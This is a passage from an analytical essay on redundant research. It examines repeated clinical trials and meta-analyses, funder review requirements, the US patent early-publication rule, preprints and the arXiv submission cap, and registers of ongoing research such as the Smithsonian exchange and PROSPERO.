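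The trials of dose and timing are harder to defend. Most of them included a group that received no tranexamic acid, although the researchers could have compared two doses without such a group. Ker and Roberts call this wasteful and unethical, and blame both the researchers and the committees that approved the trials.

### From 98 surplus trials to 15

The pooled result first became statistically significant in August 1993, after two trials. Ker and Roberts then repeated the analysis using only the better trials and a stricter standard, similar to the one that moved the date for streptokinase from 1973 to 1985.

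| Trials included | Number | Reduction in risk of transfusion | Evidence became conclusive | Trials published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 126 | 38% | March 2001 | 98 |
| Properly concealed and blinded | 38 | 32% | November 2008 | 15 |
| Also registered in advance with transfusion as an outcome | 2 | 21% | Not yet | None |

The estimated benefit shrinks as the standard rises, which suggests that weaker trials exaggerated it. A researcher who distrusted the early results in 2001 therefore had good reason to want a better trial. Ker and Roberts conclude that poor quality causes more redundant research than failure to review the evidence does.

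The second count, 15 rather than 98, may understate the waste because it leaves out the 88 weaker trials, including those that appeared after 2008. If those 88 were too weak to help settle the question and the 15 better trials came too late, 103 of the 126 trials added little to the answer about transfusion. The stricter analysis mainly changes the explanation for the waste. Most of the trials were poorly designed, and a smaller number were good trials of a question that was already settled.

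Better planning could have produced an answer with far fewer trials. Ker and Roberts calculated that a reliable pooled result would take 10,888 patients, which included a fourfold increase to allow for large differences between trials. Without that increase, their assumptions imply about 2,700 patients, roughly as many as in 34 trials of the median size. A single well-run trial with that many patients would have had a 90% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in the risk of transfusion. It could have included patients having different kinds of surgery, which would also have addressed doubts about whether results from one kind applied to another.

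A 2004 systematic review of tranexamic acid in injured patients found no eligible trials. The review prompted CRASH-2, a trial of 20,211 bleeding patients, which found that the drug reduced deaths. Some doctors then questioned whether the result applied to modern trauma care, because many of the patients came from hospitals in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers began two more placebo-controlled trials, although the benefit in CRASH-2 had not varied by region.

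### How much repetition comes from ignorance?

Ker and Roberts inferred that only 4% of the trials were done because researchers didn't know about earlier work, but this is probably too low. They relied on the reasons given in published reports, and researchers are unlikely to write that they had failed to look for earlier work. Some researchers may also have found a review only after finishing the trial, when a referee asked for one. A rough upper limit is 38%, the share of reports that could have cited a review but didn't, since some of these researchers probably knew of a review and left it out.

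Asking researchers directly gives a higher figure. Kim and Hasford describe a 2005 survey by Cooper, Jones and Sutton of researchers whose studies had recently been added to updated Cochrane reviews. Of the 24 who replied, 13 had not known of the relevant review when they designed their study, and only two said it had influenced the design. The sample is tiny, and reviews have since become easier to find, but the survey suggests that researchers were once commonly unaware of relevant reviews. Most of the aprotinin trials also date from a time when reviews were scarce.

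Researchers across medicine still often neglect systematic reviews. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* (2022) combined earlier surveys of how researchers justify new studies. On average, 42% of studies used a systematic review to justify the research, but the share ranged from 16% to 87% between surveys. Some of the others may have had no suitable review.

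Ignorance of earlier work therefore seems to explain a minority of the repetition in subjects with well-known reviews, such as propofol and tranexamic acid. It may explain more in subjects where reviews are few or hard to find. Ker and Roberts warn that more reviews will only increase waste unless the quality of trials improves. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because trials of tranexamic acid might have become more common even without reviews.

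### Reviews that repeat other reviews

Researchers also duplicate the reviews themselves. *Disorganized Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses* (2016) counted 386 meta-analyses published in 1994 and 8,203 in 2014. Siontis, Hernandez-Boussard and Ioannidis (2013), in *Overlapping meta-analyses on the same topic*, randomly sampled 73 meta-analyses of treatments published in 2010 and found at least one other meta-analysis of the same question for 49 of them (67%). Most of the overlapping work came from separate teams rather than from researchers updating their own reviews.

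In one extreme case, 11 meta-analyses in less than five years examined whether statins prevent an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation after heart surgery. All but the first found a clear benefit. Three of them pooled the same eight trials and got the same result. The three published in 2012 cited only four, two and two of the eight published in earlier years.

Some repetition of reviews is useful, because reviewers make mistakes and new trials appear. Each of the 11 statin reviews missed at least one randomised trial that was available when its authors searched. But when Siontis and colleagues compared 20 pairs of overlapping meta-analyses, 13 of the newer ones added no new outcome. Puljak and Lund (2023), in *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews*, quote the methodologist David Moher, who considers two or three similar reviews reasonable and four or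 more too many. They would allow a new review only if the earlier one used poor methods, and otherwise expect authors to update the earlier one.

*Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* (Shang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) found a case far beyond Moher's limit. Catheter ablation treats atrial fibrillation by destroying small areas of heart tissue. By the end of 2023, researchers had published 34 meta-analyses of its use in patients with heart failure, mostly based on the same ten trials. Major American and European guidelines cited only nine of the 34.

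Most of these authors knew of earlier reviews, since 79% of the meta-analyses cited at least one. But some of the duplication happened too quickly for a search of published work to prevent it. Seven of the meta-analyses on Shang and colleagues' list, all published between August 2018 and April 2019, pooled the same seven trials. Six of the seven teams finished searching for trials in February or March 2018, soon after a large new trial appeared. They were probably working at the same time, and only two of the seven had registered their plans in advance.

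Publishing a plan for a review doesn't always deter others from planning a similar one. Puljak and Lund report that 13% of 1,054 plans for COVID-19 reviews in PROSPERO, a register of reviews, closely resembled one already there.

### Which papers people cite after a review

A review also changes which earlier papers people notice. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) studied about 5.9 million articles from 1990 to 2016 to see what happened to papers after a review cited them. They looked only at reviews in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarise a field. These reviews do not have to use a set method to find every relevant study, so the results may not apply to systematic reviews of trials.

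Papers gain and lose citations as they age, so McMahan and McFarland estimated a separate citation curve for each paper and looked for a break after a review cited it. They also adjusted for how often the paper appeared alongside reviewed work in other articles' reference lists. For a paper with baseline characteristics in their model, being cited by a first review reduced citations by about 11% in every later year. Among papers that reviews had cited, the median predicted loss was nearly 40% per review. About 30% of these papers gained citations, and some more than doubled their count.

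The papers that gained citations after being included in a review tended to be those that connected separate groups of research within a field. For most of the others, later authors seem to have cited the review instead. Citing a review in place of the papers it covers can make a subject much easier for a newcomer to learn.

Researchers may overlook useful details that a review leaves out, and then have to rediscover them. For example, an expert summarising a field's main results would have had little reason to mention the eigenvector formula. McMahan and McFarland measured citations, not reading or repeated work, so they can't tell whether reviews cause this kind of rediscovery. Reviewers may also choose subjects that are about to lose attention anyway, and the statistical adjustments might not fully account for this.

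### Requiring a review before a trial starts

Researchers can cite a review and still run the trial it advised against, but funders can refuse to fund that trial and ethics committees can refuse to approve it. *Are research ethics committees behaving unethically?* (1996) criticised committees for approving placebo-controlled trials despite existing evidence. Habre and colleagues later suggested that the repeated propofol trials might be due to both pressure to publish and committees' failure to check whether new trials were clinically relevant.

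In Switzerland, neither funders nor ethics committees seem to have used this power much. For *Barriers and Facilitating Factors for Conducting Systematic Evidence Assessments* (2021), McLennan, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues interviewed 48 people involved in Swiss trials and nine funders from other countries. Some Swiss participants estimated that researchers did a systematic review before only 10–30% of trials. No Swiss funder of academic trials required one. Ethics committees might ask for more information if an application's account of earlier work was clearly inadequate, but they regarded a thorough review as the researchers' responsibility.

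Some researchers thought they already knew their field or that their idea was too new for a review to help. Others lacked the time, money or trained staff. One lead researcher said, "To be honest, up to now I have never done a systematic review."

Funders elsewhere had a reputation for demanding more, and most expected applicants to search the literature systematically. One funder of large, late-stage trials wanted a full systematic review. Most funders of smaller trials asked only for the search terms and databases applicants had used. Two funders had no explicit requirement, even though they belonged to a group whose members had agreed to fund research only when reviews or other strong evidence showed a gap.

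Researchers do use systematic reviews when a funder requires them to justify new research with existing evidence. *Using systematic reviews to inform NIHR HTA trial planning and design* (Bhurke, Cook and colleagues, 2015) examined trials funded by a British public programme with this requirement. Of 47 trials funded between 2006 and 2008, 42 had used a systematic review, and the other five had plausible reasons for not doing so, such as reviews that left out older patients. All 34 trials funded in 2013 had used one.

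This rate is far above the 42% average for medical research, but the increase between the two periods is too small to show that the programme had become stricter. If the five exceptions were spread at random among the 81 trials, all five would fall in the earlier period about 6% of the time. Several of the study's authors also worked for the organisation that ran the programme.

A citation doesn't show that the review changed the decision to run the trial. Nearly all the applicants used reviews to justify which treatments they compared, but few used them to decide how many patients to recruit or how long to follow them. The study also covered only funded trials, so its figures leave out any redundant trials that the requirement prevented, whether the programme rejected the application or researchers never submitted one.

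The programme had another safeguard that may matter more. For some trials, it searched for gaps in the evidence before inviting researchers to apply to fill them, and it updated the search before its board decided what to fund. A funder with other projects to support has less reason than an applicant to describe the evidence as incomplete. Journals that require authors to cite a review act too late to save the cost of the trial.

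Ethics committees can also stop redundant trials that need no outside funding. Kim and Hasford argue that the European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials already gives them the authority to do so. In their reading, applicants should have to show that a real clinical uncertainty remains and explain how earlier research shaped the design. They add that committees would need enough staff to check this. Their argument is a legal one, and they give no data on whether committees that apply such a test approve fewer redundant trials.

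Patients might refuse to join some of these trials if they knew about the earlier results. Ker and Roberts did not collect the information sheets that patients received in the tranexamic acid trials, so they could not tell whether patients had been told that the drug was already known to reduce transfusions. An ethics committee that did not feel able to reject a trial could still require the information sheet to include this fact.

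Any requirement for applicants to provide a systematic review has to avoid producing more duplicate reviews. If every applicant had to write a new one, ten teams applying to study the same treatment would produce ten reviews of the same trials. Some Cochrane reviews have taken more than eight years from published plan to completion, so waiting for a new review could also delay urgent research. Funders can avoid both problems by accepting a sound existing review with an updated search, as long as someone other than the applicant checks whether the review already answers the question.

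## Publishing earlier: the US patent rule of 2000 and preprints

No review can cover work that is still unpublished, and such work accounted for a third of the late finds in Martyn's survey. Publishing earlier should prevent some repetition, because it shortens the time in which others can unknowingly repeat finished work.

How much effort earlier publication saves depends on how far along other teams are. Suppose one team finishes an invention and applies for a patent while four rivals are working on the same thing or soon will be. Each rival's project takes two years and stops as soon as the first team's invention becomes public. The table shows how many months of work each rival would save.

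| Rival's position when the first team applies | Disclosure at once | After 18 months | After 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month from finishing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway through | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A year away from starting | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| Two years away from starting | 24 | 24 | 6 |

Cutting the delay in disclosure from 3.5 years to 18 months saves a lot of work for the rivals who have not yet started, but none for the two already well under way. Even immediate disclosure saves almost no work for a team that has nearly finished, like the structural biology teams that lost their races late.

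### The American Inventors Protection Act

The two longer delays in the table are roughly those before and after a change in American patent law. The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, and it never published applications that failed. In 2000 the average wait was about 3.5 years, while most other countries published applications after 18 months. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, the office began publishing applications after 18 months by default, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) calculates that this cut the average period of secrecy by about two years.

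Congress wanted to prevent "duplicative research and wasted developmental expenditures" by Americans who could not see what their foreign competitors were working on. But 26 Nobel laureates had warned the Senate that early disclosure might harm small inventors. The Act therefore let applicants keep their applications secret, as before, if they did not seek a patent abroad.

*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) used patent examiners' decisions to test whether the Act reduced duplication. An examiner who thinks a claim in a new application is obvious or not novel has to name the earlier patent that makes it so. Lück and colleagues call this a blocking by the earlier patent. If the Act worked, patents filed just after it took effect should block fewer later claims than patents filed just before, because other inventors could read about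 them sooner and avoid duplicating them.

They made three comparisons. The main one, a regression discontinuity design, covers 17,382 patents filed within a month of the change by applicants who sought protection only in the United States. Inventions filed a few days apart should be similar, so a sudden drop in blockings at the 29 November cutoff probably comes from the new rule.

Another comparison uses "twins", a US patent and a European patent on the same invention. Europe had always published applications after 18 months, so the Act made only the US twin public sooner. The last comparison, a difference in differences, compares US-only patents with US patents whose owners had also applied abroad. Foreign offices already published the second group's inventions after 18 months, so the Act should have affected that group less.

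| Comparison | Fall in blockings by US examiners | Fall in blockings by European examiners |
|---|---|---|
| US-only patents filed just before and just after the change | 9.9% to 13.3% | 5.4% to 10.2% |
| US patents and their European twins | no data | 7.2% to 7.3% |
| US-only patents and patents also filed abroad | 3.7% to 4.5% | 2.9% to 4.0% |

Lück and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 2.9% to 14.3%. They appear to have taken the 14.3% directly from a regression coefficient of −0.143, which converts to a fall of 13.3%.

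Some companies anticipated the change. Nintendo filed 33 applications in the two months around it, 29 of them on the last day of the old rule. Excluding that day did not change the results. Lück and colleagues also checked patents whose owners had opted out of early publication, about 15% of the US-only group. They matched these with similar patents from before the Act and found no significant change in blockings, as one would expect if publication caused the fall.

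### How far the blocking figures can be trusted

Many patents never block anything, and zero has no logarithm, so Lück and colleagues used the logarithm of blockings plus one. Their percentages therefore describe the fall in blockings plus one, which is smaller than the percentage fall in blockings. An earlier version of the study, *Early disclosure law reduces duplication in the US and European patent systems* (2019), gives an average of 0.23 European blockings per patent in the main comparison. If that average had dropped from 0.30 to 0.17, blockings plus one would have fallen by 10%, but blockings would have fallen by 43%. For US blockings, which averaged 1.58, a 10% fall in blockings plus one is a fall of about 16% in blockings.

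A fall of around 40% would be a surprisingly large response to seeing applications two years sooner. Part of the fall may come from a change in what examiners cite. Since the Act, most inventions have appeared in two documents, the published application and later the patent itself. Lück and colleagues counted a blocking only when the examiner cited the patent, so the count goes down each time an examiner cites the application instead, even though the overlap is the same. Hegde and colleagues found that 48% of US examiners' citations to earlier inventions were to published applications.

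Lück and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at the share of a patent's European citations that were blockings, which should stay the same if examiners changed all their citations in the same way. The share fell by 2.7 to 5.0 percentage points. But they calculated it for all 17,382 patents, apparently counting it as zero for patents that no European examiner had cited. If so, a general drop in citations would lower the share too. The twin comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because neither twin can block an application that nobody files.

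The comparison with patents also filed abroad is the safest on this point, since the US office began publishing both groups' applications at the same time. It also gives the smallest falls. Lück and colleagues think these falls understate the Act's effect, because blockings by the patents also filed abroad fell as well. American inventors and examiners mostly search American records, so the Act made those inventions easier to find too.

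Another weakness of the American figures is that they cover only rejections from March 2008 onwards, more than seven years after the inventors in the study had applied. By then, a patent granted after the average 3.5 years had been public for nearly four years under either rule. Many of the later applicants could have found it before they began, so secrecy can't explain most of these rejections. The European figures are more useful because they cover the first eight years after each application, including the period when the two rules differed.

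Taken together, the three comparisons suggest that earlier publication did reduce overlapping claims, but they leave the size of the reduction very uncertain.

### Blocked claims and repeated research

A blocked claim also may not be an independent reinvention, since some applicants knew of the earlier patent and many overcome a rejection by narrowing their claims. In a Frakes and Wasserman study of 1.4 million US applications, cited by Clancy, examiners rejected 56% at some point for lack of novelty, but only 32% failed in the end.

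Two of Lück and colleagues' findings suggest that the measure still captures some real repetition. First, applications that inventors eventually abandoned also fell, so inventors were not merely dropping a few weak claims. Second, patents rarely blocked later applications by their own inventors (0.2%, compared with 11% overall). Inventors know their own patents, so we would expect this if knowing about a patent helps people avoid repeating it.

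But an inventor who reads a rival's application may still do the same research and hire a lawyer to write claims that don't overlap with it. In that case the Act reduced paperwork but not repeated research. Lück and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 490,000 rejections by US examiners in nine years. If each rejection took ten hours of professional time, the Act would have saved about 4.9 million hours.

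For an upper limit, they suppose that 5% or 10% of all research and development was redirected into new work, which would be $33 billion to $67 billion of the $668 billion that North America and Europe spent in 2010. They say the true saving is surely lower. It is probably much lower, because a 10% fall in duplication saves only a tenth of what duplication costs. If duplication wastes 1% to 5% of spending, the range that best fits Martyn's survey, the saving would be $0.7 billion to $3.3 billion a year. Neither research spending nor the number of patents fell after the Act, so any saving probably went into other research.

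Hegde and colleagues studied about a million US patents filed in the three years before and the three years after the Act to see whether inventors changed direction. Very similar patents became less alike, while more distantly related patents became more alike. The likely explanation is that direct competitors used the published applications to avoid overlapping with each other's work, while inventors in neighbouring areas borrowed ideas from them. Later patents also began citing new inventions 12% to 20% sooner, and applications were about 6% less likely to be rejected or abandoned.

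Inventors also made nearly 5% fewer claims per patent after the Act, and narrower patents would overlap less even if the research behind them had not changed. The dot-com boom also collapsed during the six years, which could have changed what companies chose to patent. To allow for such changes, Hegde and colleagues compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions and got similar results. Some legal scholars have argued that inventors learn almost nothing from patents. The faster citations are evidence against that view, though patent examiners add some of them.

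Early publication can do little about the closest races. Until 2013, the United States gave patents to the first inventor, and the patent office had to decide who that was when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy reports 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. Rejections for lack of novelty were more than 2,500 times as common. Inventors in these disputes had often reached the same point at about the same time. Elisha Gray is said to have filed for a patent on the telephone two hours after Alexander Graham Bell, and publishing Bell's application 18 months later would not have helped him.

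### What preprints have been shown to do

Preprints bring publication forward by a similar amount. *Is preprint the future of science?* (Xie, Shen and Wang, 2021) found that papers posted as preprints reach readers an average of 14 months earlier than they would otherwise. If researchers notice them, preprints should prevent duplication in the same way as early patent publication does.

Many articles say that preprints reduce repeated work, but few measure whether they do. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) says that preprints make avoidable parallel research less likely, and cites an article from 2001. *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour* (2025) says much the same, and cites an article from 2021. Xie and colleagues found that papers with a preprint received five times as many citations as papers without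 one. This may show that people read preprints, or that researchers post their best work, but it doesn't show that anyone avoided repeating work because of a preprint.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by the US National Institutes of Health, which from 1961 to 1967 copied unpublished papers and mailed them to Information Exchange Groups of scientists in seven narrow fields, such as muscle contraction and interferon, a protein that helps cells resist viruses. Heenan and Weeks (1971), in *Informal Communication Among Scientists*, report that the groups grew to 3,663 members in 46 countries and circulated 2,561 documents. Members agreed to respect the priority of anyone who shared a finding this way.

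In 1965 the organisers sent questionnaires to all 150 members of the interferon group and got 120 replies. Just over half said that information reached them six to twelve months earlier than before. Respondents could also tick ways the exchange had speeded up their progress, and 58 (48%) ticked that it had prevented unnecessary duplication. Heenan and Weeks thought the results were of questionable value, because the questions made it obvious which answers the organisers hoped for.

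In a later survey, 466 members reported 346 occasions on which the exchange had prevented needless duplication and 1,111 on which it had informed a decision about their research, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints. The survey estimated the total savings at about $10 million a year, about 25 times the programme's expected cost in its last year.

These numbers average 0.74 prevented duplicates per respondent, which seems too high if they refer to whole projects. Most of the groups had existed for only two or three years when the experiment ended. At the 2.5% risk per project that Clancy derived from Hagstrom's survey, a scientist who belonged for two years and finished three projects a year would have expected to be beaten by a rival about 0.15 times. Members of such narrow groups may have faced a higher risk than most scientists, but many of the 346 occasions probably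 involved single experiments that would have taken days or weeks. Only 13% of members responded, and those who found the exchange useful may have been more likely to reply.

The experiment ended because journals opposed it. *The prehistory of biology preprints* (Cobb, 2017) describes a meeting in Vienna in 1966 at which the editors of leading biochemistry journals agreed to reject any paper the groups had circulated. The National Institutes of Health closed the programme within months. Most of the documents eventually appeared in print anyway, so the main benefit of circulating them was speed. ASAPbio has called for someone to repeat the survey with modern preprints.

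### Why researchers post preprints now

Recent surveys have mostly asked authors why they post preprints, and the answers can't show whether readers changed their research plans. *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints*, a survey of authors who use bioRxiv, also summarises two earlier surveys in computing. In one, 70% of computational linguists who had posted a preprint said they wanted to put a date on their ideas. In the other, 81% of researchers who work on search and information retrieval gave this reason. *The experiences of COVID-19 preprint authors* covered people who had posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and two other servers in 2020. Speed mattered to 86% of them and feedback to 31%.

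A preprint's date protects the credit for finished work, but it can't undo duplication that has already happened. For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction. One recalled two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart. Each team could show that it had not copied the other, but both had already done the research. Another said he posted preprints because someone else might publish his idea during the year or more that a conference could take to accept the paper. He also said the pace pushed researchers towards easy problems that they could finish quickly. If many people choose the same easy problems, preprints could encourage races to solve them, even as they prevent other duplication.

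Machine-learning conferences deal with such near-ties by excusing overlap with recent work. In 2024, NeurIPS, one of the largest, generally treated papers as contemporaneous if they had appeared online within two months of a submission, and told reviewers not to reject the submission because of them. ICLR, another large conference, allowed four months that year, counted from formal publication. It also said authors might be excused for not knowing about papers available only as preprints.

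Like the PLOS policy on scooped papers, these rules give researchers less reason to rush. They also keep a team's work from being wasted when the team discovers a rival's paper just before the deadline. But excusing authors who miss a preprint gives them less reason to look for one, and early disclosure prevents duplication only if other researchers look.

Deliberate coordination would save more work. *A guide to preprinting for early-career researchers* notes that rival groups can coordinate after one sees the other's preprint. They can publish together or divide up the remaining questions, as long as neither has finished.

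Preprints are harder to study than patents because patent examiners have to search for earlier versions of the same result and record each overlap, while preprint servers check submissions only briefly. A change in conference rules may offer a test of whether preprints prevent duplication. The Association for Computational Linguistics used to forbid authors from posting preprints for a period around submission, and one of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees said that it had recently dropped the rule. If preprints do prevent duplication, near-identical papers should since have become less common in that field than in similar fields whose rules did not change.

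### More papers than anyone can read

Early disclosure doesn't reduce repeated work if researchers can't find the relevant paper among all the others. Members of the 1960s exchange groups complained about the number of documents they received, and the biologist Francis Crick warned that multiple copies "pouring into our laboratory" were more than his colleagues could tolerate. Seven groups had circulated 2,561 documents in six years, as many as arXiv now receives in two days.

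arXiv's growth has also accelerated. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris partly attributes the recent increase to AI tools that make some kinds of research faster and easier. Submissions in arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response.

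Several of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees said they struggled to keep up or to filter out weak papers. The clinical trials that Robinson and Goodman studied also suggest that researchers don't search more thoroughly when there is more to find, although citations are only a rough guide to what authors have read. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, which is 40% of the relevant work if there are five such trials but 10% if there are 20.

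Earlier publication could lose its benefit if it made papers even modestly harder to find. Suppose other researchers start on a result at a steady rate over the ten years after a team finishes it, and that 60% of those who start after the paper is public find it and avoid repeating the work. If the paper appears in a journal 14 months after the team finishes, those who start before then cannot find it, so 53% of the whole group avoid the duplication. An immediate preprint raises this to 60%. But if the preprint appears among so many others that only 53% of researchers find it, the gain disappears. A small drop is enough because a shorter delay helps only the people who start during that delay, while a crowded literature makes the paper harder to find for everyone who comes later.

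If AI tools let researchers write twice as many papers, journals and conferences will also receive more of them, so preprints are not necessarily the cause of the crowding. Delaying publication would not make the papers easier to search.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, predicts that large collaborations will get round it by taking turns to submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that October, but October has an extra day, so the daily number rose by only about 1%. One month of data is too little to show whether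 the cap has slowed the growth.

Avasthi objects that the cap makes the speed at which science becomes public depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which makes it riskier to submit unusual work. Most researchers finish far fewer than two papers a month, so the cap doesn't delay them. But someone who used AI tools to finish five papers a month, and had no co-author to submit them, would add three to the queue every month. After a year, 36 papers would be waiting, and the last would take another 18 months to appear on arXiv.

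## Registers of research in progress

A register of research in progress can list a project on the day it starts, while other teams still have time to change their plans. Libraries hold only what people have already written up. Preprints make finished work public sooner, but by then other teams may have spent months on the same problem.

A register reduces duplication only if it meets four conditions. It must cover most of the projects in its field, and new projects must appear in it promptly. Researchers must be able to find the right entry, even if its authors describe the subject in different words. They must also be required to check the register at some point, such as when they apply for a grant. If a register met each condition 80% of the time, independently of the others, researchers would discover 41% of overlaps in time to help (0.8^4). If only 20% of researchers checked and nothing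 else changed, they would discover 10%.

### Thirty years of the Smithsonian exchange

In 1949 five American medical research agencies agreed to share information about the projects they were funding. Their clearing house expanded to all the life sciences in 1953 and to the physical and social sciences in 1961, and later became the Smithsonian Science Information Exchange. Elmer Staats, head of Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined it several times. *Management of Federal Materials Research Should Be Improved* (Staats, 1978) reported that about 1,300 organisations sent the exchange notices of about 120,000 projects a year, five-sixths of them from federal agencies.

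Each notice listed a project's title, researchers, funder, dates and budget, with a summary of the work. A staff of about 100 indexed the notices and, for a fee, told scientists and officials who was working on a subject. The Navy used the exchange's tables to substantially change its energy research.

The exchange cost $3.1 million to run in 1976, or about $26 for each project. The federal government was then spending $21.6 billion on an estimated 160,000 projects, an average of $135,000 each. The exchange would therefore have paid for itself by preventing 23 average projects a year, or by saving a tenth of the cost of 230. Agencies also spent money on reporting, which the Environmental Protection Agency estimated cost it $10 to $20 a project. If every agency had spent $20, the exchange would have had to prevent about 38 average projects a year to cover both costs. Expensive development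 work raises the average, so the exchange would have had to prevent more research projects of ordinary size, but still a tiny share of the total.

### What the auditors could measure

In 1973 GAO published a survey of a random sample of federal scientific, technical and health staff, of whom 579 (94%) replied. In the previous two years, 15% of respondents had discovered that they had started research someone had already done. Half of that group dropped the project.

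The 15% is more than twice the rate in Martyn's British survey, where at most 6.6% of projects duplicated other work, but it covers two years of work instead of one current project. If staff completed two or three projects each in that time, the rate per project was about 5% to 8%, close to Martyn's figure. Only 14% of the sample named research as their main job, so the rate among full-time researchers may have been higher.

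The survey also asked how people had found out. The "data banks" in the table are registers of ongoing research, including the exchange and others run by the Departments of Agriculture and Defense. Some people named more than one source.

| How staff learned of the duplication | Share of those who found any | Share of these who dropped the project |
|---|---|---|
| Informal personal contacts | 54% | 47% |
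| Technical reports | 28% | 50% |
| State, regional or national conventions | 21% | 56% |
| Local scientific meetings | 17% | 53% |
| Data banks | 15% | 61% |

Only about 13 people learned of duplication from a data bank, so the 61% in the last row could easily be chance. The first column is more reliable, and it shows that colleagues were clearly the main source of warnings. Few staff could have received a warning from the exchange, since only 17% had heard of it and 2.6%, or about 15 people, had used it.

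GAO asked a sample of users how much money the data banks had saved them. They reported only $60,000 in total, half of it from three people who each claimed more than $10,000. GAO scaled this up to project that the data banks had saved or redirected between $9 million and $42 million across the government in a year. Seven users of the exchange estimated their savings. Scaled up in the same way, their estimates come to about $4.7 million, more than twice the exchange's 1974 budget of $2.1 million. Without the largest estimate, the total is about $0.4 million.

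A House committee concluded in 1964 that the exchange had paid for itself many times over. A consultants' study later estimated that it saved $83 million in 1972 alone, based on evidence that Staats describes as similar to GAO's. The exchange may have been worth its small cost, but none of these estimates shows that duplication fell.

Comparing fields would have been a better test. A 1964 law required federal agencies to report their water research, and the exchange received notice of virtually all of it, compared with about 80% of other federal projects. If registers prevent duplication, water researchers should have repeated less of each other's work than researchers in similar fields. The auditors used water research only to show that compulsory reporting improved coverage.

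### Late and missing entries

Even the 80% may be too high. If agencies ran 160,000 projects and reported 100,000, the exchange received 63%, though agencies may have counted projects differently. Coverage also varied widely. NASA and the Energy Research and Development Administration each reported about 37% of their projects. The Environmental Protection Agency's reports fell from 2,750 in 1975 to 510 by June 1977, then rose above 1,700 after the auditors asked about them.

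Some entries arrived too late to be useful. State agricultural research centres reported to the Department of Agriculture once a year, and the department usually took another six months to pass their reports on. A project could therefore be two years old, and possibly finished, when the exchange listed it as ongoing. NASA sent entries for 1,500 university projects with no description of the research.

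Users also waited 18 days on average for an answer to a search. A quarter of the material reached the exchange as annual reports, press releases and other documents that its staff had to rewrite, sometimes changing the meaning without realising it. Some searches returned far too much, while others returned little besides the agency's own projects. The exchange could leave those projects out for a lower price, but it had not told customers this in writing.

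Agencies had little reason to improve their reporting, because they paid for it while any savings went to whoever read the entries. Defence contractors gave GAO a similar reason for refusing to supply entries to a separate military data bank, saying that preparing them was expensive and brought them no tangible benefit. Most agencies that reported reliably to the exchange already kept their own records on a computer and could send a copy. The Department of Agriculture spent only about $3,000 a year doing this.

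Staats wanted the government's budget office to make reporting compulsory for research on materials such as metals and plastics, and Congress to pass a law if the office failed to act. Compulsory reporting would have improved coverage, but researchers could still have started projects without searching the exchange. The budget office had resisted the requirement for years, even though there had been at least 15 studies of the exchange since 1961 and nearly all had concluded that it provided an essential service.

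### Why the exchange closed

The exchange depended on the government for about 90% of its income. In the 15 months to September 1976, it received $2.5 million from Congress and $1.5 million in fees, of which federal agencies paid $1.1 million. These figures come from GAO's 1977 audit, *Need To Strengthen Financial Accountability To The Congress*. The auditors did not criticise the exchange's efficiency, but they recommended dissolving the private corporation the Smithsonian had set up to run it and having the Smithsonian run it directly, so that Congress could control the money.

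The Smithsonian accounts for 1981 show a direct appropriation of $2.1 million for the exchange in 1979 and none in 1980 or 1981, the year it closed. Losing this money is the most likely cause of the closure. To replace its 1976 appropriation, the exchange would have had to collect more than two and a half times as much in fees. Higher fees would have discouraged searches that could have prevented duplication.

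Some agencies still had registers of their own. The National Institutes of Health has a searchable database of the biomedical projects it has funded since 1972. The Department of Agriculture also used its register to check grant applications for duplication, a compulsory step that the exchange lacked. But Nextgov's *USDA research efforts need management improvements* (2013) reports that a third of the competitive grants from one of the department's agencies were exempt from the check.

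### PROSPERO during the pandemic

PROSPERO, which the University of York opened in 2011, lists systematic reviews that researchers are planning or carrying out. It is free to search, and its registration form includes a question about similar reviews, which should prompt researchers to look for them before they start.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers registered reviews without checking for similar ones, or checked and went ahead anyway. Puljak and Lund report that in the study that found close copies among 13% of COVID-19 entries, more than half of the registrants who submitted the copies did not acknowledge any similar review in answer to the form's question. Fewer than a quarter mentioned one in their public entry, and only four gave a reason for repeating it, although PROSPERO had told them to make their reasons clear.

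These figures can't show how often PROSPERO prevented duplication. Someone who found an existing plan and dropped their own would have left no entry to count. The 13% also leaves out reviews that duplicated unregistered ones. Only 25% of reviews of COVID-19 treatments were in PROSPERO, so a team that searched it carefully would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding any particular review.

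Delays reduced that chance further. Researchers submitted so many plans that some plans took six months to appear, long enough for another team to finish a quick review. PROSPERO later began automatically publishing plans that had waited more than 30 days and passed a basic check, with a note that staff had not reviewed them.

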